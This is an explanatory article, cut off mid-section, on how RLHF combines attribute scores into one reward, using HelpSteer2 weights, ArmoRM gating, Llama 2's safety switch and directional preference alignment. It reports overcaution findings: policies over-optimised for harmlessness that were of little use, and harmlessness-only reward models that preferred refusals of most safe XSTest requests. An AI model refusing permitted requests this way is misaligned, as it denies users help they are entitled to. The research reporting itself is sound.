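# Combining attribute scores into one reward in RLHF: fixed weights and learned gating networks

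## Why several scores must become one number

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on judgements of its answers. It suits goals that people can recognise more easily than define, such as a clear explanation or a tactful refusal. First, people (or another language model) compare or rate responses to a set of prompts. Developers then train a reward model, which scores responses to prompts as a stand-in for those judgements. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses earn higher scores. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one part of today's post-training, alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF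 covers what a program can't check, mainly style and subtle preferences.

Some reward models output one score per response, while others output several attribute scores, one for each named quality, such as helpfulness, correctness or safety. Any rule that turns those scores into one number is called a scalarisation.

### Where training needs a single number

Ranking is the simplest case. Suppose one response scores 4 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while another scores 2 and 4. Each scores higher on one attribute, so the scores alone don't determine which response should rank higher.

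Best-of-n selection runs into the same difficulty. The developer samples n responses to a prompt, scores them and keeps the top one, so one response has to rank above the rest. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to UltraLM, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and compared its answers with those of OpenAI's older text-davinci-003. UltraLM won 76.53% of the comparisons with a single sample, 84.64% when the reward model picked the better of two, and 91.54% when it picked the best of 16. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the comparisons and had also supplied many of the ratings used to train the reward model, so part of the gain may reflect agreement with GPT-4 rather than better answers. Other pipelines also keep the worst response. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) sampled ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts and used the highest- and lowest-scoring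 ones as a new training pair.

The policy update needs a single number for a more mathematical reason. The usual aim is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model π₀:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy, KL a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β the price of drifting. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the solution:

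π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

If one response's reward is higher than another's by β, its odds against the other grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. The formula takes only one reward, r, for each response. Nobody can list every possible response, so an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses and adjusts the policy to favour those with higher reward. For their PPO run, Wang and colleagues combined the attribute scores of each HelpSteer2 response into one "goodness" score, then subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation.

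### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

The commonest way to get one number is to ask for nothing else. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one, which gives a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The Bradley-Terry model, which is much older than language models, turns a difference in reward into a probability of being chosen:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

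Zeng and colleagues derive the logistic formula by modeling a noisy judge, who perceives each response's true reward plus a random error and picks the response with the larger sum. The formula follows exactly if the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve.

Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), averaged over the pairs. When the reward model scores the two responses equally, the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If the rejected response leads by 2, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it does not change if every score for a prompt is shifted by an amount that depends on the prompt alone. As Wang and colleagues note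 in the HelpSteer2 paper, a response with a Bradley-Terry reward of 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response with a reward of 2 on another.

### What ratings record and pairs leave out

A preference label records which response an annotator preferred, but not why. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), who introduced NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* dataset, worried that a reward model trained on such labels might learn to reward incidental features of the data, such as length. They had about 200 annotators in the United States rate 37,120 responses, scoring each on its own from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Rating responses individually also scales better, because the number of ratings grows linearly with the number of responses per prompt, while the number of possible comparisons grows quadratically.

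An example from the annotators' guidelines shows how one response can score high on some attributes and low on others. The prompt is a paragraph about blue light and eye damage, with the instruction to summarise it in two sentences. The first response just copies the opening sentence. It gets 0 for helpfulness and 1 for correctness, but 4 for coherence because the copied sentence is clear. Two proper summaries each get 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for verbosity. They differ only in complexity, where one gets 3 and the other 2.

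UltraFeedback used machine ratings, which are cheaper than human ones. Cui and colleagues used 17 language models to generate 255,864 responses to 63,967 instructions, four to each. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and it saw all four responses at once so that it would apply the same standard to each. In a separate pass, it wrote a critique of each response and gave an overall score from 1 to 10. The HelpSteer team distrusted GPT-4 ratings that no human had checked. Cui and colleagues tested GPT-4 against human annotators on 400 comparisons, and it agreed with individual annotators 59.7% of the time. The annotators agreed with one another only about as often, so GPT-4 did no worse than a typical annotator on those comparisons.

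Most users who collected ratings turned them back into pairs. Cui and colleagues averaged the four aspect ratings of each response and labelled the response with the higher average as chosen. This discards both the individual attributes and the size of the gap. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't recover the difference, because how strongly it pushes the two scores apart depends on the gap between the model's current scores, not the gap between the ratings. Ties are lost entirely. When the HelpSteer2 team built pairs from helpfulness ratings, they had to drop every pair with equal scores, which left 7,221 of roughly 10,100 pairs.

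Cui and colleagues partly addressed this problem by subtracting a margin m inside the loss, −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m), where m grows with the rating gap. If each gap is divided by the largest possible gap of 4, the pair rated 1 and 5 gets a margin of 1 and the pair rated 2 and 3 gets 0.25, so the reward model has to separate the first pair further. They also tested whether rating by aspect helped. A reward model trained on the averaged aspect ratings predicted human choices with 71.0% accuracy across four datasets, against 69.9% for one trained on GPT-4's overall score. However, GPT-4 saw the four responses together when it rated aspects and one at a time when it gave overall scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rating by aspect.

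None of this proves that ratings make better training data than pairs. Comparing two answers is easier than rating them, and an annotator who hesitates between a 3 and a 4 may still know which answer is better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) was the first to compare the two approaches using both kinds of annotation for the same responses, and then combined them. The combined reward model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. It ranked first among more than 140 models in October 2024. Researchers have since built a harder successor, RewardBench 2.

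### From a response to k scores

A reward model that predicts ratings needs only a small change to a language model. A language model processes text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token its final layer holds a list of d numbers, the hidden state. Normally an output layer converts the hidden state into a guess at the next token. The developer removes that layer, passes the prompt and response through the network, and takes the hidden state h at the last token, by which point the network has processed the whole text. A new linear layer, the regression head, multiplies h by a matrix W with d rows and k columns. Out come k numbers, one per attribute:

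(r₁, …, r_k) = Wᵀh

Training minimises the squared error, the sum over attributes of (predicted score − human rating)². For the copied sentence about blue light, the target is (0, 1, 4, 1, 1). A prediction of (1, 1, 3, 1, 1) is off by 1 on helpfulness and by 1 on coherence, so its squared error is 2. Because each target is a number on a fixed scale, the loss also determines the level of the scores, which Bradley-Terry training leaves undetermined.

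Developers must merge datasets to get attributes that no single dataset covers, but those datasets may use different rating scales. To train the reward model ArmoRM, Wang and colleagues merged eight datasets with 19 attributes in total. HelpSteer's ratings ran from 0 to 4, UltraFeedback's went as high as 10, and a safety dataset had only true or false. Errors on the widest scale would have dominated the squared loss, so the team mapped every scale linearly onto the range from 0 to 1, with true as 1 and false as 0. A 3 on HelpSteer's scale, for example, becomes 0.75. Rescaling does not make scores from different datasets mean the same thing. HelpSteer's helpfulness scores came from human raters and UltraFeedback's from GPT-4 with different instructions, so the team kept them as two separate attributes.

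The other problem was missing labels. A HelpSteer response, for example, has ratings for only five of the 19 attributes. The loss for each response therefore includes only the attributes that somebody rated. Filling the blanks with zeros would have taught the model that every HelpSteer response was unsafe. But the trained model outputs all 19 scores for every response, and some are extrapolations. For instance, the safety score of a text summary is based on what the model learned from different kinds of conversations.

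### The weighted sum

The k scores still have to become one. Most methods use a weighted sum:

R(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · rᵢ(x, y)

The score rᵢ depends on the prompt and the response, while the weight wᵢ depends at most on the prompt, so two responses to the same prompt share the same weights. Subtracting the rejected response's attribute scores from the chosen response's gives a vector d, the score difference. The chosen response gets the higher reward when Σᵢ wᵢ(x) dᵢ is positive. The two good summaries of the blue-light paragraph differ only in their complexity scores. A positive weight on complexity therefore gives the more learned summary the higher reward, a negative weight gives it to the plainer one, and a zero weight leaves a tie.

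Methods differ in where the weights come from. A developer can set them by hand, as in UltraFeedback's plain average, which gives each aspect a weight of one quarter. A developer can also fit them to preference data, by putting Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ into the Bradley-Terry loss and searching for the weights that best predict people's choices. Both approaches use the same weights for every prompt, as does HelpSteer2's goodness score. The weights can instead vary with the prompt. In ArmoRM, a small gating network takes the prompt as input and outputs a weight for each attribute. Wang and colleagues justify the gating network by arguing that safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer but hardly matters when it asks for help with mathematics.

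How much an attribute affects the ranking depends on its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores, not on the weight alone. In HelpSteer2, the correctness ratings have a standard deviation of 1.27 and the coherence ratings 0.65, since nearly all the responses were coherent. With equal weights, correctness would therefore affect the total about twice as much as coherence. The overall size of the weights matters only for the policy update. Doubling every weight doesn't change any ranking or best-of-n choice, but it has the same effect on the policy objective as halving β, so the policy moves further from its starting point.

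### One request, two winners

When one response is better on every attribute, it gets the higher combined score under any positive weights. The choice is harder when the attributes disagree. In an example from *Safe RLHF* (2023), a user asks how to become a serial killer. Response B wins on helpfulness because it follows the instruction more completely and is better organised, but Response A wins on harmlessness.

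In a made-up example, A scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness, while B scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness. The two weights add up to 1.

| Weight on harmlessness | R for A | R for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 | A |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.26 | A |

The switch comes at a weight of about 0.47. The attribute scores don't determine whether the weight should be above or below that value, so whoever sets the weight decides whether training pushes the policy towards the instructions or away from them.

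Putting a very large weight on harmlessness can make a model less useful. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers reported that some of their policies had over-optimised harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness and were of little use. They partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which in effect changes the weights without stating them. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) have since measured the same tension in reward models, in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's data, using helpfulness pairs only, harmlessness pairs only, or both. The harmlessness-only models preferred the right response for 98.67% of the requests in the XSTest benchmark that a model should refuse, but for only 5.76% of those it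 should answer. Models trained on both kinds of pairs often did worse than the specialised ones.

One of their examples is a request about an email, where the harmlessness model scored a refusal higher because it treated the request as a breach of privacy. Suppose the refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.0 for harmlessness, and the informative answer scores 0.9 and 0.7. The answer gets the higher combined score if the weight on harmlessness is below 0.73, so any fixed weight between 0.47 and 0.73 handles both this request and the serial-killer one. If the harmlessness model makes a worse error and scores the answer 0.05, the weight must be below 0.46. The serial-killer request still needs a weight above 0.47, so no fixed weight handles both. The developer must either let the weight change with the prompt or correct the harmlessness score.

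## Fixed weights set by hand or fitted to preferences

The simplest way to combine attribute scores is for the developer to choose k weights once and use them for every prompt, although no single set can suit them all. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, from June 2024, is a good case study because its developers published their weights, the spread of the underlying ratings, and the results of training policies on the combined score.

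### HelpSteer2's goodness score

The HelpSteer2 reward models predict the same five attributes that annotators rated for the original HelpSteer. To train policies, Wang and colleagues combined three of them:

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

They chose these weights because they best separated chosen from rejected responses on the prompts in RewardBench. Complexity and verbosity don't count.

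In the paper, the reward model built on Llama 3 70B reaches 88.8% accuracy on RewardBench, and the one built on NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B reaches 92.0%. These accuracies come from weights listed in the appendix, which cover all five attributes, and not from the formula above.

| Score | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B model, RewardBench | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.40 |
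| 70B model, goodness score for policies | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 340B model, RewardBench | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.33 |

The goodness score is the 70B model's formula with the last two terms removed, so the 88.8% belongs to a different score from the one that trained the policies. (The appendix has a typo in the 340B model's helpfulness weight. NVIDIA gives it as 0.3 on the model's page and recommends that row of weights to anyone who wants a single number.)

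The two missing terms can change which response scores higher. Suppose two responses are equally correct, coherent and complex. Response A is thorough and scores 3.5 for helpfulness and 3 for verbosity. Response B is brief and scores 3.0 and 1. Under the goodness score, A leads by 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.325. The five-attribute formula also subtracts 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 from A's lead, so B leads by 0.475. Any verbosity weight below about −0.16 would put B ahead. If A and B were the top and bottom of a ranking used to build a training pair, the policy would learn to write like A under the goodness score and like B under the five-attribute formula.

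### Tuning weights on the benchmark that grades them

According to the HelpSteer2 appendix, the five-attribute weights came from a search for optimal values. The appendix doesn't name the data, but three of the 70B model's weights are the ones the team chose on RewardBench prompts, so the search almost certainly used RewardBench too. NVIDIA's follow-up, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, reports using RewardBench to search a grid from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each weight of its five-attribute model. That makes 21 values per attribute and about 4.1 million combinations, although many are positive multiples of one another and rank responses identically.

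An accuracy obtained this way is a best case. In some of the benchmark's pairs, the two responses score nearly the same, so a small change in the weights flips their order. The search picks the weights that order the most of these pairs correctly. Some of those successes are luck that won't carry over to new pairs, because they depend on quirks of these responses or on a doubtful label. The usual remedy is to choose the weights on one set of pairs and report the accuracy on another. The HelpSteer2 team had set aside 5% of its data for validation and could have used it to choose the weights.

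The inflation is probably small. Only the ratios between the weights affect a ranking, so the search fitted just four free numbers, far too few to memorise 2,985 pairs. The 340B model also beat ArmoRM, the next-best model in the paper's comparison, by 1.2 points. Still, without a score on separate pairs, nobody can tell how much of that lead came from the search.

A more serious worry is that the weights may suit RewardBench better than they suit people. The 70B formula gives complexity a larger weight than coherence. Yet when annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference explained their choices, 30.3% of the explanations discussed coherence and only 8.0% discussed complexity, as classified by a language model. One possible reason is that mathematics and coding make up a quarter of the overall RewardBench score, while the HelpSteer2 team filtered out prompts containing code. More technical language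 may accompany better answers in the benchmark without mattering much to these annotators.

The follow-up also compared the weighted sum with a single helpfulness score, using Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the base model for both. A reward model with five attributes and weights chosen by search scored 92.4 on RewardBench, while one trained only to predict helpfulness scored 93.0. The five-attribute model did better only in the category that tests fine distinctions between good chat responses, by 85.5 to 84.2.

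That result doesn't show that the weights did any harm. The grid included a weight of 1 for helpfulness and 0 for everything else, so the five-attribute model's helpfulness score alone could not have beaten 92.4. The extra 0.6 points must therefore come from training on helpfulness alone, or from chance, rather than from discarding the other scores afterwards. Still, the weighted sum scored lower even though its weights were tuned on the test itself. The team also liked the simplicity of a single output, which leaves no scores to conflict and no weights to set.

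The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) presented the weighted sum as something users could apply to the five attribute scores. NVIDIA's following reward model, *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward* (October 2024), outputs one score, so it has no attribute weights to compare with the earlier ones. The page for the older hosted model, *nemotron-4-340b-reward*, now displays a request to move to another model.

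The two published sets of five weights differ most in how they split weight between helpfulness and correctness. The 70B model's helpfulness weight is 81% of its correctness weight, and the 340B model's is 41%. This difference need not reflect a disagreement about values, because both models learned from the same ratings, in which helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94. When two scores are so closely correlated, shifting weight from one to the other changes few rankings, so the search can arrive at almost any split between them.

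### Nominal weight and actual influence

The goodness weights add up to 1.9, of which helpfulness has 34%, correctness 42% and coherence 24%. Those are nominal shares. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of the HelpSteer2 ratings gives a rough measure of actual influence:

| Attribute | Weight | Nominal share | Standard deviation | Weight × deviation | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
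| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 34% | 1.27 | 0.83 | 39% |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 42% | 1.27 | 1.02 | 48% |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 24% | 0.65 | 0.29 | 14% |

Coherence has slightly more than half the influence its weight suggests. The developers would have had to raise its weight to about 0.88 to bring its influence up to 24%. By the same arithmetic, dropping the other two attributes also looks like a larger change. In the five-attribute formula, complexity comes to 0.38 and verbosity to 0.30 in absolute size, so each moves the total slightly more than the coherence term the team kept.

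An attribute's influence also changes when the responses change. The original HelpSteer dataset, which Wang and colleagues built from the responses of an older 43-billion-parameter model, had an average coherence rating of 3.30 out of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.77. On those ratings, the same three weights would have given coherence about 19% of the influence. In HelpSteer2, stronger models raised the average to 3.64, and the ratings varied less. A developer who reuses weights for a newer generation of models may therefore change the relative influence of the attributes.

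These percentages are substantially limited as a guide to rankings because they use the spread of human ratings over all responses to all prompts. A ranking depends on the spread of the reward model's predicted scores among responses to the same prompt. If every model answers a difficult question wrongly, the low correctness ratings widen the overall spread but don't help rank those answers. Predicted scores also tend to vary less than ratings, because a model that minimises squared error stays close to the average when it is uncertain. This shrinkage is probably greatest for attributes that annotators found hard to agree on. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the HelpSteer2 annotators reached 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness but only 0.43 for coherence, so the real influence of coherence may be below 14%.

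A developer can check whether each attribute's influence matches its nominal share by sampling several responses per prompt, scoring them, and measuring each attribute's spread within prompts. Dividing each score by that spread before weighting would make them match. But if coherence hardly varies, the division magnifies the reward model's errors in scoring it. The standardisation in HelpSteer2's PPO run neither corrects the attributes' relative influence nor magnifies such errors, because it rescales the total after the attribute scores are summed.

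### Fitting the weights by logistic regression

A grid search is a crude way to fit weights, and it becomes impractical as attributes multiply. With ArmoRM's 19 attributes, even three candidate values each would make more than a billion combinations. The Bradley-Terry loss offers a better method. If dₙ is the score difference of the n-th preference pair and w·dₙ its weighted sum, then

P(the chosen response wins pair n) = σ(w·dₙ)

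L(w) = −Σₙ log σ(w·dₙ)

This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with the score differences as inputs and the attribute weights as coefficients. Fitting changes only the k weights, not the reward model's attribute scores.

The regression omits the usual intercept, a constant term. Swapping the two responses turns d into −d and should turn a probability of p into 1 − p, but an intercept would break that symmetry by favouring one position. Annotators do sometimes favour a position. In the HelpSteer2-Preference data, they preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, although stronger models may have written more of the second responses. A developer who suspects position bias can subtract the scores in the order the annotators saw the responses, fit an intercept to account for the bias, and leave it out when scoring new responses.

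To find the best weights, an algorithm follows the slope of the loss downhill. Writing pₙ for the probability that the current weights give to the annotator's choice, the slope is

∇L = −Σₙ (1 − pₙ) dₙ

Each pair therefore moves the weights in the direction of its own score difference, and moves them further when the current weights rank it wrongly. The difference is multiplied by 1 − pₙ, which is 0.05 for a pair with pₙ = 0.95 and 0.8 for one with pₙ = 0.2. The loss is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. If some set of weights ranks every pair correctly, scaling those weights up will always lower the loss further, so developers commonly add a small penalty on the size of the weights.

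Fitting weights by loss and searching for the most accurate weights can give different results, because accuracy only counts whether each pair is ranked correctly, while the loss also depends on how confident the prediction was. The loss also determines the overall size of the weights, which doesn't affect accuracy. The fitted weights are close to zero if annotators choose almost at random and large if they choose consistently. The fit can also use annotators' ratings of how strongly they preferred a response. HelpSteer2-Preference multiplied each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better". This raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7 when training whole reward models, and the same multiplication works when only the weights are being fitted.

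Weights can be fitted to ratings instead of preferences. For the original HelpSteer data, Wang and colleagues used least squares to predict each response's helpfulness rating from its ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. This linear fit explained 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. The remaining 27% could be noise, or it could reflect how people's judgement depends on the prompt. ArmoRM's developers also tried fitted fixed weights, as a comparison for their gating network.

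### What a negative weight means

Two invented groups of pairs are enough to show how a fit produces a negative weight. In the first, the responses are equally verbose and one is a point more helpful. Annotators choose the more helpful response 80% of the time. The fitted helpfulness weight has to reproduce that figure, so it is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. In the second group, one response is a point more helpful and also two points more verbose, and annotators choose it only 60% of the time. The lead must now equal log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41:

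1.39 + 2 × (verbosity weight) = 0.41

The verbosity weight is therefore −0.49. It is negative even though annotators chose the longer response in most of the second group, because they chose it less often than its extra helpfulness would predict. If the developer had left out helpfulness and fitted verbosity alone, the weight would have been +0.20. A negative weight on an attribute means that if two responses score the same on everything else in the formula, the one that scores lower on that attribute gets the higher reward. A negative verbosity weight doesn't mean that people usually choose short responses, and adding or removing another attribute can change its sign.

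A negative weight on verbosity is unsurprising, because the HelpSteer2 guidelines define verbosity as a spectrum from succinct to wordy, with neither end better. One of their examples asks whether a paragraph about a pop song contains any religious comments, yes or no. The response "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for both complexity and verbosity. A full sentence making the same point gets 3 for helpfulness, 1 for complexity and 2 for verbosity. Both get 4 for correctness and coherence. The one-word answer leads by 0.65 on the goodness score and by 0.90 under the five-attribute 70B formula, where the longer answer's verbosity penalty outweighs its complexity bonus.

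Some of the dislike of length in preference data comes from the annotation instructions. Under the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, annotators had to penalise unnecessary verbosity and prefer the shorter of two responses that tied in every other respect. Such near-ties affect the fitted weights because annotators still agreed on a preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. A developer who fitted five weights to these pairs should expect a negative weight on verbosity, which would partly measure how well the annotators followed the guidelines.

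However, a linear penalty rewards lower verbosity at every level. If the other scores hold steady, cutting verbosity from 1 to 0 raises the reward as much as cutting it from 4 to 3, although the first cut may leave an answer too terse. HelpSteer2 also used SteerLM, a method that trains a language model to produce requested attribute values. Requesting 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence but only 2 for complexity and verbosity gave better responses than requesting 4 for everything. A reward that peaks at a verbosity of 2 needs a curved term, such as a penalty on the squared distance from 2, because a linear term has no peak between the ends of the scale.

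### Policies trained on the goodness score

Two of the HelpSteer2 experiments trained policies on the goodness score. Both started from a Llama 3 70B model that the team had fine-tuned on about 100,000 example conversations. One used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of chosen and rejected responses without scoring new responses during training. Its first round used pairs built from human helpfulness ratings alone. In the second round, called "iterative DPO", the team used the goodness score to select new training pairs. The other experiment used PPO, with the standardised goodness score as the reward throughout.

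| Model | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 7.96 | 0.6025 | 32.87 | 39.6 | 1,514 |
| DPO on helpfulness pairs | 8.04 | 0.6321 | 30.70 | 41.8 | 1,532 |
| Iterative DPO with goodness score | 8.09 | 0.6328 | 29.17 | 42.5 | 1,492 |
| PPO with goodness score | 8.13 | 0.5629 | 33.17 | 39.9 | 1,497 |

MT Bench consists of 80 two-part questions, and GPT-4 Turbo grades the model's answers out of 10. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, each with several possible answers, and the model's score is the share of probability it puts on the true ones. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena Hard measure how often a GPT-4 judge prefers the model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses mostly simple requests and corrects for answer length, while Arena Hard uses difficult requests, more than half of them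 about code.

The gains attributable to the goodness score are small. Moving from ordinary to iterative DPO added 0.05 on MT Bench and 0.7 on Arena Hard, where the margin of error is over 2 points, but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 1.5 points. The team acknowledged that most of DPO's improvement had already come from the helpfulness pairs. PPO gained 0.17 on MT Bench and almost nothing on AlpacaEval or Arena Hard. The MT Bench gain may be overstated, because the team also used that benchmark to choose which checkpoint to keep. The lack of a verbosity penalty did no visible damage, since both policies wrote slightly shorter answers than the starting model.

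PPO's TruthfulQA score fell from 0.6025 to 0.5629, although correctness had the largest weight in the reward. Wang and colleagues suspected that the choice of prompts caused the drop. HelpSteer2 contains few multiple-choice questions, so nothing in the training would have stopped the policy from getting worse at that format. If they were right, the policy lost some skill at multiple-choice tests but didn't become less truthful in ordinary conversation.

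The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The first round of DPO also used HelpSteer2 prompts, which had the same shortage of multiple-choice questions, yet its TruthfulQA score rose by 0.03. The team attributed that rise to the close correlation between helpfulness and correctness, which ought to have helped PPO too. The two runs differed in algorithm, reward and the strength of the penalty for drifting, so any of these could explain the different results. A PPO run with other weights, or a version of the test with free-form answers, would have helped narrow down the cause.

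The choice of training algorithm can affect results much more than the choice of scoring rule. In the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, PPO and a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, trained the same starting model on the same single-score reward model. PPO reached 58.6 on Arena Hard and REINFORCE reached 85.0. Because the algorithm can make that much difference, we can't judge from the HelpSteer2 table whether 0.65, 0.8 and 0.45 were good weights. The table does show that a policy can train on them without collapsing, and that weighting correctness heavily doesn't guarantee a better score on a truthfulness test.

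### Leaving the weights to the user

All these weights represent the developer's idea of a good trade-off, or an average annotator's. Some users want a full explanation and others want two lines. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, proposed a way to let each user decide, which they called Directional Preference Alignment. The user supplies two numbers, v₁ and v₂, and a single policy tries to maximise

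R = v₁ × helpfulness + v₂ × verbosity, where v₁² + v₂² = 1

The condition makes the pair of numbers a unit vector, which is a vector with a length of 1. Ranking depends only on the vector's direction, so fixing the length means each trade-off is described by exactly one pair. The condition also allows negative weights. Under the more usual convention, which *Meta-Aligner* (2026) follows, weights must add up to 1 and can't be negative, so a user who dislikes long answers would need a separate attribute for brevity.

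Suppose one response scores 70 out of 100 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and another scores 62 and 40. A user who cares only about helpfulness sets the direction to (1, 0), and the first response gets the higher reward. With (0.8, −0.6), the totals are 20 and 25.6, so the second does. The developers trained only on directions between (1, 0) and roughly (0.71, −0.71). They saw no need for positive verbosity weights because reward models tend to give longer answers higher helpfulness scores, so training a policy for helpfulness already makes it wordier.

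They used a form of best-of-n selection to make the policy respond to these numbers. For each prompt, they drew five directions at random and had the current policy write 16 responses for each. A reward model scored the responses, and the one with the highest R for its direction went into the training data, with the direction written into the instructions before the prompt. Fine-tuning on these examples taught the policy to associate the numbers with a style. The developers repeated the process for four rounds on Mistral-7B, a small open model. An earlier method, SteerLM, had users request exact attribute values, which may be impossible to satisfy together. For example, nobody can write a perfectly helpful summary of *Romeo and Juliet* in very few words. Specifying a direction avoids this problem because some response is always the best available in that direction.

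On 2,000 held-out prompts, the trained policy achieved better combinations of helpfulness and brevity than SteerLM or a DPO model from the same starting point, but the scores came from the reward model that had selected the training data. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, the policy still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues suggested that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo had different preferences. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) mixes separately learned changes to a model's parameters, one set for helpfulness and one for verbosity, and scores the results with the same 2024 reward model.

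The developers also warned that the method inherits the reward model's flaws, so the policy may learn to produce harmful content that the reward model fails to detect, and neither of the user's two numbers relates to safety. The chosen direction also applies to every prompt until the user changes it, so someone who wants a one-line answer to a factual question and then a long essay has to reset the numbers in between.

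## Predefined rules that are not weighted sums

Every weighted sum lets a high score on one attribute make up for a failure on another. Suppose a reward model scores answers to a mathematics problem from 0 to 1 on correctness, clarity and brevity, with equal weights. A correct but rambling answer scores 1, 0.5 and 0.3, an average of 0.60. A wrong answer that is clear and short scores 0, 0.95 and 0.95, an average of 0.63, so the wrong answer gets the higher reward.

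A larger weight on correctness can fix that ranking. If correctness is either 0 or 1, a weight larger than the other two combined puts every correct answer above every wrong one. This guarantee does not hold when the important attribute can take intermediate values, or when scores have no upper limit, as with Bradley-Terry rewards. Even where it holds, the sum rewards clarity and brevity in wrong answers, so if the policy gets every attempt at a hard problem wrong, training pushes it towards the clearest and shortest wrong answers. Developers have tried several rules that limit how much high scores on some attributes can make up for a low score on another.

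### Switching between two scores

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. A single model would have had to learn both to pick the better response and to tell adversarial prompts from safe ones. During PPO, each response received only one of the two scores:

R = safety score, if the prompt has a safety flag or the safety score is below 0.15

R = helpfulness score, otherwise

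Meta had flagged the training prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. The 0.15 threshold is a second check for unsafe responses to unflagged prompts. Both scores lie between 0 and 1. The team converted the selected score to log(R / (1 − R)), which reverses the sigmoid, and then standardised it to keep training stable and balance the reward against the KL penalty.

One could describe the rule as a pair of weights, 1 for one score and 0 for the other. Unlike the weights in a weighted sum, these can swap between two responses to the same prompt.

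On Meta's safety test set, the threshold had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, meaning that 89% of the responses it caught were unsafe, but it missed 45% of the unsafe ones. A missed response to an unflagged prompt is scored on helpfulness alone. Raising the threshold would catch more unsafe responses but would also override the helpfulness scores of more safe ones.

On flagged prompts, helpfulness doesn't count, so it can't compensate for low safety. This also means that a curt refusal and a refusal that explains the danger and suggests where to get help differ in reward only if their safety scores differ. On other prompts, the switch can produce odd rankings. Suppose response A scores 0.14 for safety and 0.90 for helpfulness, while B scores 0.30 and 0.05. A falls below the safety threshold, so its reward is its safety score, 0.14. B passes, so its reward is its helpfulness score,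 0.05. A gets the higher reward despite being less safe, because its safety score is compared with B's helpfulness score as if the two were on a common scale.

Meta's human evaluations can't show whether the switch works better than a weighted sum. The 70-billion-parameter chat model won 36% of comparisons with the ChatGPT of the time and tied 31.5%, but that result reflects the whole training process, including several rounds of fine-tuning on best-of-n samples before Meta added PPO.

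### Summing log-sigmoids

A gentler rule lets each attribute's contribution level off once the response is good enough on that attribute. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived such a rule from the goal that the trained policy should behave like the starting model π₀ restricted to responses that are good on every attribute.

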